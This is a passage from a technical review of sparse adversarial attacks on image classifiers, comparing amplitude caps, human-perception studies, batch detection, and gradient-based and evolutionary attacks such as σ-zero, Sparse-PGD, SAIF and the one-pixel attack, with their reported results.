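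where κ sets the overall strength. The table applies the formula to a pixel of value 0.4 in five surroundings, with κ = 0.8, the value Croce and Hein use for MNIST, and standard deviations that divide by three.

| Surroundings | Above, below | Left, right | *s* (col) | *s* (row) | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat region | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0 | 0.236 | 0 |
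| Texture | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.163 | 0.082 | 0.23 |
| Diagonal edge | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.39 |
| Faint noise | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.08 |

The formula protects the vertical edge by taking the smaller of the two deviations. The image varies strongly from left to right there but not at all from top to bottom, and a single altered pixel would break a clean line. A diagonal edge gets no such protection, and its cap is the largest in the table. The square root raises small values more than large ones, which gives the attacker more room, but it also gives a nearly flat region whose pixels differ by only 0.02 a cap of 0.08.

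For colour images, the change is proportional to the pixel's own values, so a black pixel can't change. Channel *j* of pixel *i* becomes (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)*x*ᵢⱼ, with λᵢ between −κ and κ. All three channels share λᵢ, so they rise or fall together and the pixel gets lighter or darker without changing its hue much.

These caps add little difficulty to the search, since they only replace each pixel's limits of 0 and 1 with tighter ones, but they make attacks less successful. Croce and Hein attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images with and without the local cap, using κ = 0.4 and giving the capped attacks a budget ten times larger. The table gives the accuracy that remained under the strongest attack of each kind.

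| Training | Ordinary accuracy | 10 pixels, no cap | 100 pixels, local cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 79.9% | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 80.4% | 13.8% | 53.2% |
| Against uncapped sparse attacks | 82.3% | 46.0% | 34.6% |
| Against capped sparse attacks | 76.2% | 5.6% | 62.8% |

Capped and uncapped sparse attacks are, in practice, different threats. Training against dense attacks helps considerably against capped sparse attacks, presumably because these make the moderate changes that such training covers. Training against uncapped sparse attacks helps much less, and training against capped ones gives almost no protection against attacks that change ten pixels without a cap.

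### Total variation

Caps treat each pixel separately. Total variation also measures how the changes fit together. For a grid of values *z* with rows *r* and columns *c*, a common definition adds up the absolute differences between direct neighbours:

$$\mathrm{TV}(z) = \sum_{r,c} |z_{r,c+1} - z_{r,c}| + \sum_{r,c} |z_{r+1,c} - z_{r,c}|.$$

It can be applied to the perturbation alone. Here are two perturbations of a 5 × 5 patch, each changing four pixels by 0.5:

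$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&.5&0&.5&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&.5&0&.5&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&.5&.5&0&0\\ 0&.5&.5&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the left, each changed pixel differs by 0.5 from all four neighbours, so the total variation is 4 × 4 × 0.5 = 8. On the right, each changed pixel has only two unchanged neighbours, so the total is 4. The two perturbations have the same ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes.

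Total variation can also be computed on the altered image, so that it takes the background into account. Raising the centre pixel from 0.4 to 0.6 in the flat region of the earlier table adds 0.2 for each of the four neighbours, or 0.8 in all. In the textured patch, the same change raises the sum of the four differences from 0.6 to 0.8, an increase of only 0.2. Penalising total variation therefore steers changes towards texture, much as the local cap does, but it only discourages a visible dot, whereas the cap forbids one. An exact program described later includes total variation.

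### What people notice

All these rules are guesses about human vision, and experiments with observers support them only in part. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any pixel norm predicts when people notice a change. They showed online participants 299 × 299 pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation until they could just see a difference. For most patterns, each step was one of the 256 brightness levels. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all four attention checks. The just-noticeable changes to a photograph differed in size under each norm, whereas a norm that measured visibility would give them all the same size.

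| Photograph | Values changed | Median change when noticed (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | Red only, in 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 |
| Panda | Red, green and blue, in 96 scattered pixels | 31 |
| Cat | Red only, in 288 scattered pixels | 62 |
| Cat | Red only, in 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | All colours, in a central block of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | All colours, in the whole image | 9.5 |

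The first four patterns each change 288 colour values, all by the same amount. Every pixel norm would therefore predict the same threshold within each pair, but the thresholds differ by a factor of nearly two. People more readily notice changes that affect all three channels of a pixel or that are near an animal's eyes. The last two rows are evidence against the idea that changing fewer pixels is always harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the block's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

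The ℓ0 count fails because it ignores amplitude. Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at 128 levels, the largest change available. The ℓ1 norm works badly for comparing sparse changes with dense ones. On the panda image, the median participant noticed the 96 scattered full-colour pixels at a total change of 8,928 levels, but noticed a dense gradient attack only at about 1.07 million, 120 times as much. The ℓ3 norm fitted the responses best of the measures tested, though still poorly. Participants could return to the original image at any time, which probably made changes easier to spot than they would be in practice.

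Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, found more support for the ℓ0 count as a measure of visibility. Eighteen observers in a controlled laboratory compared 360 adversarial images with their originals and rated the damage on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". After a curve was fitted to each measure, the ratings had a correlation of 0.885 with the ℓ0 count, 0.914 with the ℓ2 norm and 0.517 with the ℓ∞ norm. The best of fifteen measures of image fidelity reached 0.977. But the images came from six gradient attacks, none of them presented as sparse, each run at five strengths. The high correlation for ℓ0 shows that the count rose with the strength of those attacks, but it is little evidence of how well the count predicts the visibility of twenty scattered pixels.

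*GreedyFool* (2020), which introduces a pixel-based attack guided by a model of human vision, reports a test of how noticeable sparse attacks are. Sixty participants had five seconds to score how noticeable the changes to CIFAR-10 images were, from 0 to 10. They rated the one-pixel attack the most noticeable of three attacks in most of the ten classes. This fits the trade-off, although the comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival attack. The result doesn't contradict the unnoticed red value in the experiment by Sen and colleagues, because one pixel is a far larger part of a 32 × 32 image and the one-pixel attack may change all three of its channels.

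More seriously, a sparse change can also visibly alter what the picture shows. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 201 people to name handwritten digits from MNIST. One group saw the originals and named 95% correctly. A second group saw images from the saliency-map attack, with 4.9% of the pixels changed on average, and named 97% correctly. A third group saw digits that a member of the team had edited by hand so that both people and the network would misread them. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, about 35 of 784, and the participants gave the original label only 3% of the time.

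Participants in that study named digits and did not look for tampering, so it did not measure whether the saliency-map changes were noticeable. It does show that changing around 35 pixels of an MNIST image can alter the correct label, which robustness tests usually assume stays the same for any change within the budget. A network that kept its answer under every such change would sometimes be wrong by human standards. Exact verifiers can handle budgets of five or six pixels, well below 35.

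### What the word "imperceptible" rests on

Few attack papers test their claims on people. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over a hundred citations, used pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest offered no justification.

The evidence that sparse attacks are hard to see is often a set of example images. Croce and Hein call their locally capped perturbations "imperceivable" based on enlarged examples shown beside the results of other attacks. The examples are persuasive, but a reader sees only a handful, and Croce and Hein report no test with observers. Duhme and colleagues rely on formulas. In addition to their two sparsity measures, they define three measures of smoothness, two of which are based on how much a perturbation changes when it is blurred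 or filtered. They prefer sparsity measures that give little weight to tiny changes, arguing that people can't see them.

Other researchers do use human observers, mostly for different kinds of attack. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested ℓ2, ℓ∞, compression, distortion and recolouring attacks, but no sparse ones, and found that a distance computed from a neural network's features tracked visibility well. In *IAP* (2025), 28 participants picked out an ordinary adversarial patch in 94.5% of cases, but only 4.2% when the patch was designed to be invisible, though a patch is not a set of scattered pixels. These groups are also small by the standard of *How Real Is Real?* (2024), a framework for human tests of attacks that aren't bound by a norm, which calls for at least 600 people for each combination of attack and model.

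None of these experiments tested the local-variation cap. The nearest evidence is the threshold of 31 levels for 96 scattered pixels on the panda, or about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein's uniform cap for ImageNet, 0.05, is less than half that, so a typical viewer might well miss a hundred changes of that size in a similar photograph. However, their example altered many more pixels, and a threshold measured on a photograph of a panda may not hold for one of a clear sky.

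### Automatic detection

A program may detect a perturbation that a person doesn't notice. The detector in *USAD* compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, using the values in the classifier's last layer before the output rather than the pixels. One statistic measures whether these values are more or less spread out than for clean images. For the other, the detector adds random noise to each image and measures how the values change, since adversarial images often lie close to a decision boundary and react differently. It sets the alarm threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and recomputing the statistics, which holds the false-alarm rate at 5%.

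*USAD* tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against Sparse-PGD, Zhong and Liu's attack, with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. The detector flagged essentially every adversarial batch at all four budgets. The test followed the protocol of the main experiments, in which a batch typically held 50 images, all adversarial.

The sparse attacker in that test did not adapt to the detector. The only adaptive attack tested was dense, and it lowered the detection statistics while searching for a wrong label. With batches of ten images, the spread statistic alone then caught 18.6% of the batches, down from 100%. The combined detector still caught 81.8%, and 99.8% with batches of twenty. It is unknown how well a sparse attacker could lower the statistics in the same way. Changing only a few pixels may leave little freedom to do so, but amplitude caps that allow more pixels to change would restore some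 of it.

An attacker can hide adversarial images more easily by mixing them with ordinary ones. In a test with dense attacks and batches of 50, the detection rate fell to 35% when four fifths of the images were clean. By the team's analysis, the detector needs roughly four times as many images to keep the same detection rate when the adversarial share is halved. When only 1–2% of the images were adversarial, the detector had little power even with batches of 1,000, so it offers little protection against someone who needs to fool the classifier only once.

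## Sparse attacks that follow gradients

An attacker making a sparse perturbation must choose which pixels to change and how much to change each one. Once the pixels are fixed, choosing the amounts is an ordinary dense attack restricted to those pixels, which projected gradient descent handles well. Choosing the pixels is harder because the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient.

Gradient-based attacks choose which pixels to change in three main ways. SparseFool replaces the network with a linear classifier, for which effective pixels are easy to find, and repeats this until the network's prediction changes. σ-zero and ATOS start by changing many pixels, then reduce the number using a smooth function that approximates it. Perturbation factorisation, SAIF and Sparse-PGD give every pixel a separate on-off variable and optimise these variables alongside the amount each pixel changes.

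### SparseFool

SparseFool (2018) works in rounds. Each round starts by running DeepFool, an older dense attack that quickly finds an image just across the decision boundary, the surface where the margin is zero. SparseFool computes the margin's gradient at that image and treats the boundary as a flat plane perpendicular to the gradient. It then moves the current image to the plane by changing pixels in order of gradient magnitude, largest first, as in the earlier ℓ1 example. If the network's classification hasn't changed, the next round starts from the altered image.

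One round is enough for the six-pixel classifier because its boundary is flat. A network's boundary is nearly flat only close to the image, and a sparse perturbation moves the image far, so the image can reach the plane that approximates the boundary without crossing the true boundary. Modas and colleagues therefore aim beyond the plane by an adjustable factor. A larger factor gives more successes in fewer rounds but changes more pixels. In their tests on MNIST, SparseFool's perturbations were 2.9 times as sparse as those of the saliency-map attack, and it ran 4.7 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were 2.4 times as sparse, and it ran 15.5 times as fast.

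Newer attacks are much stronger than SparseFool. Zhong and Liu tested it against Sparse-PGD on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 20 pixels. The network correctly classified 54.5% of images under SparseFool and 9.1% under the better version of Sparse-PGD. SparseFool has no setting for a budget, which puts it at a disadvantage in tests like this.

### σ-zero step by step

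σ-zero, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, looks for the minimum perturbation, measured in entries. It approximates the count with

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001,$$

where *d* is the number of entries in the image. An unchanged entry contributes 0 and a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, but a change of 0.03 contributes only 0.47. The approximation therefore undercounts small changes. If every one of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image moves by one brightness level, the sum is only about 47.

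The attack tries to minimise

$$\max(m(x+\delta),\,0) + \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer is still } y] + \tfrac{1}{d}\,\hat\ell_0(\delta).$$

The middle term is 1 while the network classifies the image correctly and 0 once it doesn't. Since the last term is always below 1, every adversarial image has a lower total than every image that the network still classifies correctly. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, this one therefore doesn't need to tune a weight between success and sparsity for each image. The middle term has no useful gradient, so the search mostly reduces the margin until the attack succeeds and then reduces only the approximate count.

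By default, Cinà and colleagues run 1,000 rounds of the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest move equals the step length η. This length starts at 1 and gradually shrinks.
2. Take the step and clip the image to valid values.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. If the image is now adversarial, raise τ by 0.01η to force a sparser perturbation. Otherwise lower it by the same amount.
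5. If the image is adversarial and has fewer changed entries than the best one so far, store it.

The attack returns the stored perturbation, or reports failure if it never found one.

Step 3 erases small changes in every round, so they cannot build up. An unchanged entry becomes part of the perturbation only if a single step moves it by at least τ. In the first round, this requires a gradient at least 30% as large as the largest. Here are the first three rounds for the six-pixel classifier, whose margin is 1.2 before the attack.

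| Round | Changes to pixels 1–6 | Margin | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.6, −0.5, −0.3, 0, 0) | −1.44 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 0.47, 0, 0.7, 0, 0) | 1.05 | 2 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.6, −0.5, 0, 0, 0) | −1.20 | 3 |

The first step produces an adversarial image with four changed pixels. In round 2 only the approximate count has a gradient, which is largest for pixel 4, the pixel with the smallest remaining change. The step is still so long that this change overshoots from −0.3 to 0.7, and the image is no longer adversarial. Round 3 produces an adversarial image again, now with three changed pixels. Pixel 3 has half the gradient of pixel 1, so if τ is still near 0.3 when the step length falls below 0.6, pixel 3 cannot change again once its change has been set to zero. The next adversarial image then changes only pixels 1 and 2, and two pixels is the true minimum.

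Cinà and colleagues also tested the attack with parts removed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 entries, but without the threshold it changed more than 3,000. The approximate count is flat at zero, so it barely rises when an untouched entry changes slightly. Removing the normalisation in step 1 raised the median to 65, and also replacing the adaptive threshold with a fixed one raised it to 505. With normalisation, the fixed threshold did about as well as the adaptive one. Every variant kept the approximate count, so the experiment doesn't show how much that term contributes.

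### How few entries σ-zero needs

The table gives the median number of changed entries and, in brackets, the average time per image on an A100 graphics processor. FMN is a fast attack designed for several norms. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

| Network | σ-zero | FMN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-DDN | 16 (0.3 s) | 29 (0.2 s) | 19 (0.8 s) |
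| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019, trained against ℓ∞ | 11 (0.7 s) | 26 (0.6 s) | 16 (4.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's, trained against ℓ1 | 32 (0.4 s) | 52 (0.2 s) | 34 (5.3 s) |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 (1.2 s) | 12 (0.7 s) | 7 (232 s) |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, trained against ℓ∞ | 23 (5.7 s) | 58 (4.3 s) | 31 (178 s) |

σ-zero is about as fast as FMN and finds slightly sparser perturbations than the far slower Brendel–Bethge attack. These medians include images that the network misclassified from the start, which need no change. On one ImageNet network with 62.6% ordinary accuracy, this helps bring the median down to 3 entries.

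Cinà and colleagues also emphasise that σ-zero succeeds on every image for nearly every network, but that is with no limit on the number of changed entries. Success rates under a limit are more informative. With at most 24 changed entries, σ-zero fooled Carmon2019 on 76.5% of images and the ℓ1-trained network on 38.6%, again including images misclassified before the attack.

### ATOS and groups of pixels

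ATOS extends the smooth count from single entries to groups. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use

$$\sum_{G} \left(1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\delta_G\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right),$$

where δ_G is the part of the perturbation inside group *G*. If each group is one entry, the sum approximates the entry-wise count. If each group holds the three colour values of a pixel, it approximates the pixel-wise count. Overlapping square windows encourage the changes to gather in a few regions.

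σ-zero keeps σ fixed and removes small changes with a threshold, whereas ATOS reduces σ as it goes. The sum is convex when σ is large enough, so the search begins with an easy sparsity term and halves σ after every 200 steps. For pixel groups σ starts at about 1.73 and ends ten rounds later at 0.0034, slightly less than one brightness level. Rounding to the 256 available levels then removes the smallest leftovers. If the attack fails, it doubles the weight on misclassification and starts again.

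The pixel version fooled all the networks on every image tested. In untargeted attacks it changed 6 pixels on a small CIFAR-10 network and 98 on an ImageNet ResNet-152, where PGD with a simple pixel projection needed 393. On a vision transformer, ViT-S/16, it changed 211 pixels, while PGD changed 170 and an earlier gradual attack changed 142 but failed on 0.1% of images. Heshmati and colleagues say their attack changes the fewest pixels with only one exception, but the exception they give is a different network. They did not compare it with σ-zero or Sparse-PGD, so its place among current attacks is unclear. The window version, which changes pixels in groups, changed more of them, 666 on the ResNet-152.

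### On-off variables: perturbation factorisation and SAIF

The remaining attacks represent the perturbation as the product of two factors. One gives an amount of change for each entry or pixel, and the other, the mask, is 1 where the attack applies that change and 0 elsewhere. *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this form to formulate the search as a mixed-integer program with exactly *k* ones in the mask.

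They did not solve the program with an exact solver. Instead they replaced the requirement that each mask value *G*ᵢ be 0 or 1 with two continuous conditions:

$$0 \le G_i \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(G_i - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac{N}{4}.$$

No value between 0 and 1 lies more than ½ from ½, so the sum can reach *N*/4 only if every value is 0 or 1. The two forms are therefore equivalent, but the second condition describes the surface of a sphere, which is not convex. The ADMM algorithm keeps two copies of the mask, one satisfying each condition, and penalises differences between the copies and the mask more and more heavily. The method alternates between updating the mask this way and updating the amounts by gradient descent. Fan and colleagues note that convergence cannot be guaranteed because these updates are inexact, although the method always converged in their experiments.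 Writing the problem in mixed-integer form is not enough to prove that a solution is optimal. That would require a solver that bounds what every other mask could achieve.

Targeted attacks using perturbation factorisation succeeded on every image, changing an average of 539 entries on CIFAR-10 and 56,218 on ImageNet, about a fifth of the image in each case. The team set *k*, the number of entries to change, to match Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack so that they could compare the sizes of the changes, so these counts are not minima. On CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 norm was 0.435, against 0.805 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) tested perturbation factorisation on ImageNet with much tighter limits, and found that it failed at every setting they tried and took 1,142 seconds per image.

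SAIF uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to limit both the sparsity and the amplitude of the perturbation. In each step, the algorithm uses the gradient to find the allowed point that would be best if the classifier were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. For the mask, that point has ones at up to *k* entries where the gradient indicates the largest improvement. For the amounts, it has every entry at the amplitude cap. The allowed sets are convex, so each step stays within the limits and the algorithm needs no projection.

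However, the mask's values must sum to at most *k*, which is an ℓ1 limit. The average of a mask that selects entries 1 and 2 and one that selects entries 2 and 3 is (0.5, 1, 0.5). Its values sum to 2, but it changes three entries.

Imtiaz and colleagues report that SAIF had 100% untargeted success against an ordinary Inception-v3 on ImageNet when it changed 100 entries with no effective amplitude cap, compared with 32% for SparseFool. With changes capped at 10 brightness levels, changing 1,000 of the 268,203 entries was enough on 89% of images. SAIF took 15 seconds per image. Its reported 91.2% success on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 after changing one colour value is harder to accept, because FMN needed a median of 7 entries on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in tests by Cinà and colleagues. The architectures differ, but part of the gap might also arise because a mask whose values sum to 1 can spread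 over many entries.

SAIF does poorly against networks with some robustness. When Zhong and Liu let it change 20 pixels, it reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.2%, but that of an ℓ∞-trained network only to 42.7%. Even PGD with the simple pixel projection reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to half that.

### Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD also separates the mask from the amounts, but it fixes the budget at *k* whole pixels. It keeps a continuous score for each pixel, and the mask selects the *k* pixels with the highest scores. In each round, the attack moves the amounts by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, as dense ℓ∞ PGD does, and moves the scores along their own gradient. Selecting the top *k* has no useful derivative, so the attack skips that operation when computing the scores' gradient.

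That gradient depends on each pixel's effect on the loss multiplied by its stored amount, even for pixels outside the mask. This lets the attack avoid the problem with simple projection in the six-pixel example, where pixels 4 and 6 stayed selected forever. Suppose the mask selects pixels 4 and 6 while all six stored amounts are at their most damaging limits. The products are then 1.0 for pixel 1 and 0.9 for pixels 2 and 3, but only 0.24 for pixel 4 and 0.1 for pixel 6. If all the scores start similar, those of pixels 1 to 3 rise fastest and the mask soon switches to them.

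The stored amounts of unselected pixels therefore matter, and Zhong and Liu handle them in two ways. The projected version updates only the selected pixels. An unselected pixel keeps its random starting amount, which may change the pixel in the wrong direction and lower its score. The unprojected version updates every pixel, weighting each update by the pixel's score. It explores more widely, but the gradient it follows does not match the actual perturbation. Both versions draw new random scores if the mask stays the same for three rounds without success.

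Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with Sparse-PGD and with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, at fixed budgets. σ-zero had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 22 of 26 settings on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On XCiT-S12 with a budget of 100 entries, it succeeded on 78.8% of images, against 66.3% for the better version of Sparse-PGD and 45.9% for Sparse-RS. Three of the four exceptions were on one ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network, where unprojected Sparse-PGD led by up to two percentage points. The tests counted changed entries, whereas Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD for whole pixels. Cinà and colleagues also ran Sparse-PGD for 1,000 rounds instead of the 10,000 that Zhong and Liu use.

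### Sparse-AutoAttack

For evaluations, Zhong and Liu combine both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS into Sparse-AutoAttack. The three attacks run in sequence for up to 10,000 rounds each, and each runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under each attack alone and under the combination, with a budget of 20 pixels.

| Training | Projected | Unprojected | Sparse-RS | Combined |
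|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ (PORT) | 9.1% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Against ℓ2 (PORT) | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Against ℓ1 (ℓ1-APGD) | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Against simple projected PGD | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Against Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Against Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Following gradients works better than random search on the networks trained against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. On the networks trained with sparse examples, Sparse-RS, which searches randomly, does far better than either version of Sparse-PGD, and alone it comes within half a percentage point of the combination. Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking, meaning that the gradient no longer points towards changes that would fool the network, although such changes exist.

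On a V100 graphics processor, Sparse-PGD took 42 to 45 minutes to attack the sTRADES network on 1,000 images, Sparse-RS took 59 minutes, the combination took 148 and simple projected PGD took 750. Sparse-PGD's larger advantage is that it clearly beats Sparse-RS when both are limited to fewer than about 1,000 rounds.

### What a stationary point guarantees

Some of these attacks have convergence guarantees. Heshmati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ATOS converges to a stationary point, where no small move improves the objective to first order. Imtiaz and colleagues cite a similar result for Frank–Wolfe, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* steps. These results do not guarantee that the final image is adversarial, because the objective can also level off while the margin is positive. They also do not guarantee that the perturbation is the smallest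 possible.

The six-pixel classifier has a stationary point of the second kind, a local minimum of σ-zero's objective that changes pixel 3 by −0.9, pixel 4 by −0.3, pixel 5 by about 0.1 and the others by less than 0.004. The margin is zero, so the attack has succeeded with three sizeable changes. To reach the two-pixel solution, the search would have to enlarge the change to pixel 1 or 2, which at first raises the approximate count by more than shrinking pixel 5 lowers it. A method that takes only small downhill steps therefore stays at the local minimum. σ-zero's long early steps and Sparse-PGD's random restarts can escape such points, but neither is guaranteed to find the global minimum.

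A convergence theorem is also a poor guide to an attack's strength. Only SAIF has one, but Sparse-PGD was far stronger on every CIFAR-10 network trained with ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks that Zhong and Liu tested. Against the networks trained with Sparse-PGD itself, the two attacks were almost equally strong on CIFAR-10, and SAIF was stronger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

### Training against sparse attacks

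Adversarial training needs an attack that works in a few steps, because the attack runs on every batch of training images. Sparse-RS with 20 rounds was too weak, so Zhong and Liu train with 20 rounds of Sparse-PGD. They choose the projected or unprojected version at random for each batch, restart the scores after ten unchanged rounds instead of three, and use a larger pixel budget than in testing. Their sAT networks use standard adversarial training, while sTRADES balances accuracy on the original images against the similarity of the network's outputs before and after the attack.

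On CIFAR-10, the sTRADES network had 61.7% robust accuracy, and its accuracy on clean images was only four points below that of an ordinary network. On ImageNet-100, an sAT network had 86.2% accuracy on clean images and 61.2% when the attack could change 200 pixels, while an ordinary network had 0% under the same attack. On photographs of traffic signs, with 600 pixels open to attack, the sAT network had 85.4% accuracy and the ordinary network had 0.3%.

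Zhong and Liu's own patch attacks show that the first two robust accuracies are too high. Their structured version of Sparse-PGD chooses positions for whole patches instead of single pixels. Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so an attacker allowed 20 pixels can make any change that this patch attack can make. The patch attack reduced the sTRADES network's accuracy to 46.7%, so the network's true robust accuracy at 20 pixels cannot be higher than that. The difference is much larger on ImageNet-100, where two 10 × 10 patches, which cover at most 200 pixels, reduced the sAT network's accuracy to 10.0%, compared with the reported 61.2%.

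Zhong and Liu present these results as evidence that robustness does not extend to unfamiliar kinds of perturbation. But the patches fall within the original pixel budget, so the attacks on scattered pixels missed adversarial examples that they could have found. A likely reason is that scattered pixels can be arranged in far more ways. A CIFAR-10 image has about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels, but only about 400,000 pairs of positions for a 3 × 3 patch.

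Training on patches helps against patches, and a network trained that way kept 72.3% accuracy under the 3 × 3 attack. For scattered pixels, the improvement over dense training is smaller than it appears from the headline figures, and on ImageNet-100 a better search may eliminate most of it.

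## Evolutionary and random search for pixels to change

Some black-box attacks change a few pixels, run the classifier and use its scores to decide what to try next. Each run is a query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of an attack's efficiency. A network's owner can also use these attacks to test it when its gradients are misleading.

A global optimisation method looks for the best solution in the whole search space instead of improving a single starting point, but it is not necessarily guaranteed to find that solution. Su and colleagues say only that their evolutionary search is more likely than gradient descent or greedy search to find the global optimum. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the same attack as homing in on a globally optimal solution, but the algorithm does not guarantee this.

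### Differential evolution in the one-pixel attack

The one-pixel attack describes each candidate perturbation with five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A three-pixel candidate has 15 numbers. The search starts with 400 candidates at random positions, with random colours. In each generation it creates 400 children by differential evolution. Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues, in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability*, give the standard formula:

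$$\text{child} = a + F(b - c),$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are three different candidates picked at random. Su and colleagues set *F* to 0.5 (their paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus). If *a* = (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), *b* = (20, 8, 250, 100, 30) and *c* = (14, 4, 150, 120, 70), the child is (13, 14, 250, 30, 70): a new pixel near *a*'s, with a redder colour.

Each child is compared only with the parent that has the same index in the population, and the better of the two survives. In a targeted attack, this is the one that gives the target class a higher probability. Because a child can replace only one parent, a single good candidate cannot displace the rest of the population at once. The search stops after 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. It stops earlier if the target class's probability exceeds 50% or, in the untargeted ImageNet attacks, if the correct class's probability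 falls below 5%.

These stopping rules do not check whether a solution is optimal. As the candidates become more alike, *b* − *c* shrinks and the children stay closer to their parents. If all 400 candidates reach the same pixel and colour, every child is a copy, and the search cannot move to another pixel, even one that would fool the network.

| CIFAR-10 network | Evolution, Kaggle images | Random search, Kaggle images | Evolution, original test images |
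|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The last column is the better guide to the attack's success rate because, on the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the networks had classified correctly. The Kaggle version contains blurred and otherwise altered images, and the results on it also count images that the networks had already misclassified. The comparison with random search is hard to interpret because the paper gives the random search budget both as 100 trials per image and as 80,000 evaluations, equal to the attack's. On ImageNet, the attack fooled an AlexNet on 16.0% of images.

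### What trying everything would cost

The one-pixel attack needed between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on average to produce an adversarial image on the three CIFAR-10 networks. A simple exhaustive search can use fewer. If each colour channel may only be 0 or 1, a pixel has eight possible colours, and testing all of them at all 1,024 pixels takes 8,192 queries. The same queries work for every target class. The table gives the number of queries needed to test every choice of one or two pixels, first with extreme values only and then with all 256 levels per channel.

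| Image | One pixel, extremes | One pixel, all levels | Two pixels, extremes | Two pixels, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 1,568 | 200,704 | 1.2 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 8,192 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 34 million | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 401,408 | 8.4 × 10¹¹ | 8.1 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10²³ |

At 100,000 queries per second, a full one-pixel search of a CIFAR-10 image would take two days. A two-pixel search would take under six minutes with only extreme colours and about 47 million years with all colours. A full search that finds nothing proves that no attack of that size exists among images stored with 256 levels per channel, while a search of extreme colours rules out only attacks that use those colours.

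### CornerSearch

Croce and Hein's attack, CornerSearch, begins with this one-pixel test, which takes little computation. Under their local-variation cap, it tests the two ends of each pixel's permitted range instead. If any change makes the network misclassify the image, the attack stops. Otherwise, it ranks all the single-pixel changes by how much each raises a rival class's score relative to the correct class's. It makes one ranking for each rival class and another using the highest-scoring rival after each change.

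The attack then combines changes from the top *N* = 100 places of a ranking. It draws the change in place *i* with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2},$$

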